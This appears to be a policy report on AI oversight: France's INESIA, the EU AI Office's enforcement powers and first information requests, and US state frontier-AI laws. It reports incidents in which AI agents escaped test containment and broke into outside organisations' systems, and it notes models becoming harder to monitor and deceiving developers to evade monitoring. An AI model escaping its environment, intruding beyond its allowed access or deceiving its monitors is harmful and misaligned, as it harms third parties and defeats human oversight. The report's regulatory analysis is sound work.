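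Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes INESIA's mission as bringing together the four bodies, all of which already existed. The government created no new legal entity, so the members kept their own staff and budgets. The clearest sign of new money is a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, which LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) describes. But the programme belongs to Inria, and even if INESIA controlled all the money and spent it in a single year, the sum would be less than a quarter of AISI's annual budget.

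Defence leadership thus brought INESIA no obvious extra money, but it may have brought direct access to the prime minister and the standing to make ministries cooperate. ANSSI also knows how attackers get into French networks. It has less reason than the NSA to keep software flaws secret, because France leaves foreign spying to separate intelligence services. But the SGDSN, which oversees ANSSI, serves the whole security establishment, so the conflict over secrecy could still arise there.

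INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents it as part of an effort to gain influence through safety expertise, because France is far behind the United States and China in building models. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* reports that the institute has also held a scientific day on how AI affects the security of critical information systems. This work could help hospitals or power companies protect themselves, but INESIA cannot make a developer change anything.

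If INESIA concluded that a new model from Mistral, a Paris company, could help criminals shut down a water system, it could warn Mistral, French ministers and the public. But the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so only the Commission's AI Office could use the Act to demand Mistral's test results or order it to withdraw the model. France would have to rely on whatever separate national-security powers it has.

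### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises all developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and developers of the most advanced models have extra duties. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model, then assess and reduce "systemic" risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of control.

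Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the same duties in some other way.

If the Office worried that a model could help attackers break into power grids, it would normally start by talking to the developer's technical staff, an approach the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If that did not settle the matter, the Office could demand documents, and then access to the model so that its own staff or independent experts could test it. It could also require the company to reduce the risk or, in a serious case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, although a recall would do little if the model were open-weight.

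The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

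A published law sets out both developers' duties and the AI Office's powers, so developers can read in advance what the Office may ask for. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had to work out from a private letter what the US Commerce Department wanted. It is harder to predict how the Office would judge a particular model, because what counts as "systemic risk" is open to argument.

The Act has come into force in stages, and the EU has postponed some of it:

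| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual content about people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants (postponed from August 2026) |
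| 2 August 2028 | Rules on high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (also postponed) |

The delay affects organisations that build or use high-risk systems. When the delay was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that it would not change the powers over general-purpose models. The timetable for frontier developers therefore stayed the same.

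### The first use of those powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Developers with the most advanced models got additional questions about how they handle systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until the requests went out.

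The Office then faced a harder case involving two accidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. AISI, by contrast, can only ask again if a company gives it too little information.

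Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape from. The Office also called a special meeting of its independent experts on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

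In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It had therefore used its power to request information but had not yet ordered changes or imposed fines in these cases.

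Officials have mentioned the stronger powers publicly. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

It is too early to know whether any of this has reduced risk. A company that must explain to a regulator how it contains its agents has a reason to check the containment first, but OpenAI and Anthropic already had strong reasons to check after such public failures. The Commission has not published their answers.

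### Exemptions for research and defence

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the summer's incidents, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as a test of the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

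The Act's text supports both sides. One article excludes testing before release, but another requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the EU wrote the exemption to keep regulators out of laboratories, and a court might hesitate to narrow it just because one experiment went badly.

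The answer matters beyond these two companies because a model may be most dangerous when staff first run it, before anyone knows what it can do or has built safeguards. If the exemption applies, the AI Office could investigate a chatbot that gave a student bad instructions but might have no authority over an unreleased model that attacked a hospital during a test.

The Act also exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. If a developer sells a model to the public and the French army builds targeting software on it, the developer must still meet its usual obligations for the public model, but the AI Office has no authority over the targeting software. If a police force later used the same software, the exemption would not cover that use.

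EU treaties leave national security to member states, so the Commission could hardly have claimed authority over it. But the AI Act's exemption is much wider than the temporary one in US ozone law. European governments never have to justify keeping a military AI system outside the Act. The AI Office therefore could not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

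### State laws in the United States

Most frontier developers are American, and many are headquartered in California. The federal government has no general law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which civilian officials enforce.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the European threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million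 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Fines for later violations can reach $3 million. If a company discovered an incident at noon on 1 March, it would have until noon on 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California.

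Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits partly address a weakness in the other two laws, which mostly have companies describe their own precautions.

The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European fine for a company of that size could be hundreds of times larger than the state penalty. State penalties may work better through publicity, or by giving prosecutors a false statement to use in court, than through the money.

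The duty to report is also narrow. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall outside both definitions. The compute threshold leaves another gap, because developers keep finding ways to train strong models with fewer calculations.

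The three laws give states the mildest form of coercive authority, the power to make companies disclose information. None of them lets a state official test an unreleased model or stop its release. Congress could remove even this power, since the draft Great American AI Act would override many state AI laws. Even so, state legislatures created duties with deadlines and fines while CAISI still depended on voluntary agreements.

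### Staff, secrets and speed

The AI Office has more legal power than AISI but may be too small to use it well. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that Lawfare cites, considers the planned staff and money inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the compliance and safety teams got every new post, they would have 110 people together. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, although it has no enforcement role.

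Staff numbers matter because much of the Office's evidence comes from the companies it regulates. In November, civil-society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they asked for the Office to have the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing use and test results. Without that capacity, if a developer reported that a model had failed every test of hacking ability, the Office might struggle to discover that the tests were flawed. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that signed a similar appeal in July, wants the Office to concentrate its few enforcers on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

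A civilian regulator may also lack secret information. After Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. In reply, Virkkunen cited support from the EU's cyber-security agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That agency can help judge whether a model finds real software flaws, but it could not tell a correct answer about nuclear weapons from a wrong one.

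France could provide the EU's AI Office with scientists who have security clearance. It is the only EU country with nuclear weapons, and the SGDSN helps decide who in France may see its defence secrets. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the AI Office could use its legal power to get access to a model and then ask cleared French scientists to judge the model's answers. The Office could do this without handing its authority to a defence body, but France would have to agree, and other member states might object to one government's experts examining their companies.

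Speed is harder for a civilian regulator to acquire. The Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models taken offline on the day it sent its letter. The AI Office could not act until August on incidents that companies had disclosed in July, and it may not open a formal investigation until January. Part of this delay is a one-off, because the Office's powers were new. The rest comes from gathering evidence and giving companies a chance to answer, which also protects them from mistakes and political favouritism. If a model were causing harm while the Office built its case, Europe would depend on the company to switch it off voluntarily.

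The Commission may also decide not to use its strongest powers. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". A large fine on OpenAI or a recall of one of its models could bring a similar response. A recall would also deprive European companies of useful tools, including some that help them find their own security flaws, and developers might launch fewer models in Europe in future.

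The AI Office has conflicts of interest even though it is civilian. Its parent body promotes the use of AI in Europe as well as regulating it, and about half of the Office's staff work outside the compliance and safety teams. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". Company insiders can report violations to the Office confidentially, and businesses that build on these models can also complain through confidential channels, but a complaint does not by itself oblige the Office to order a test or impose a fine.
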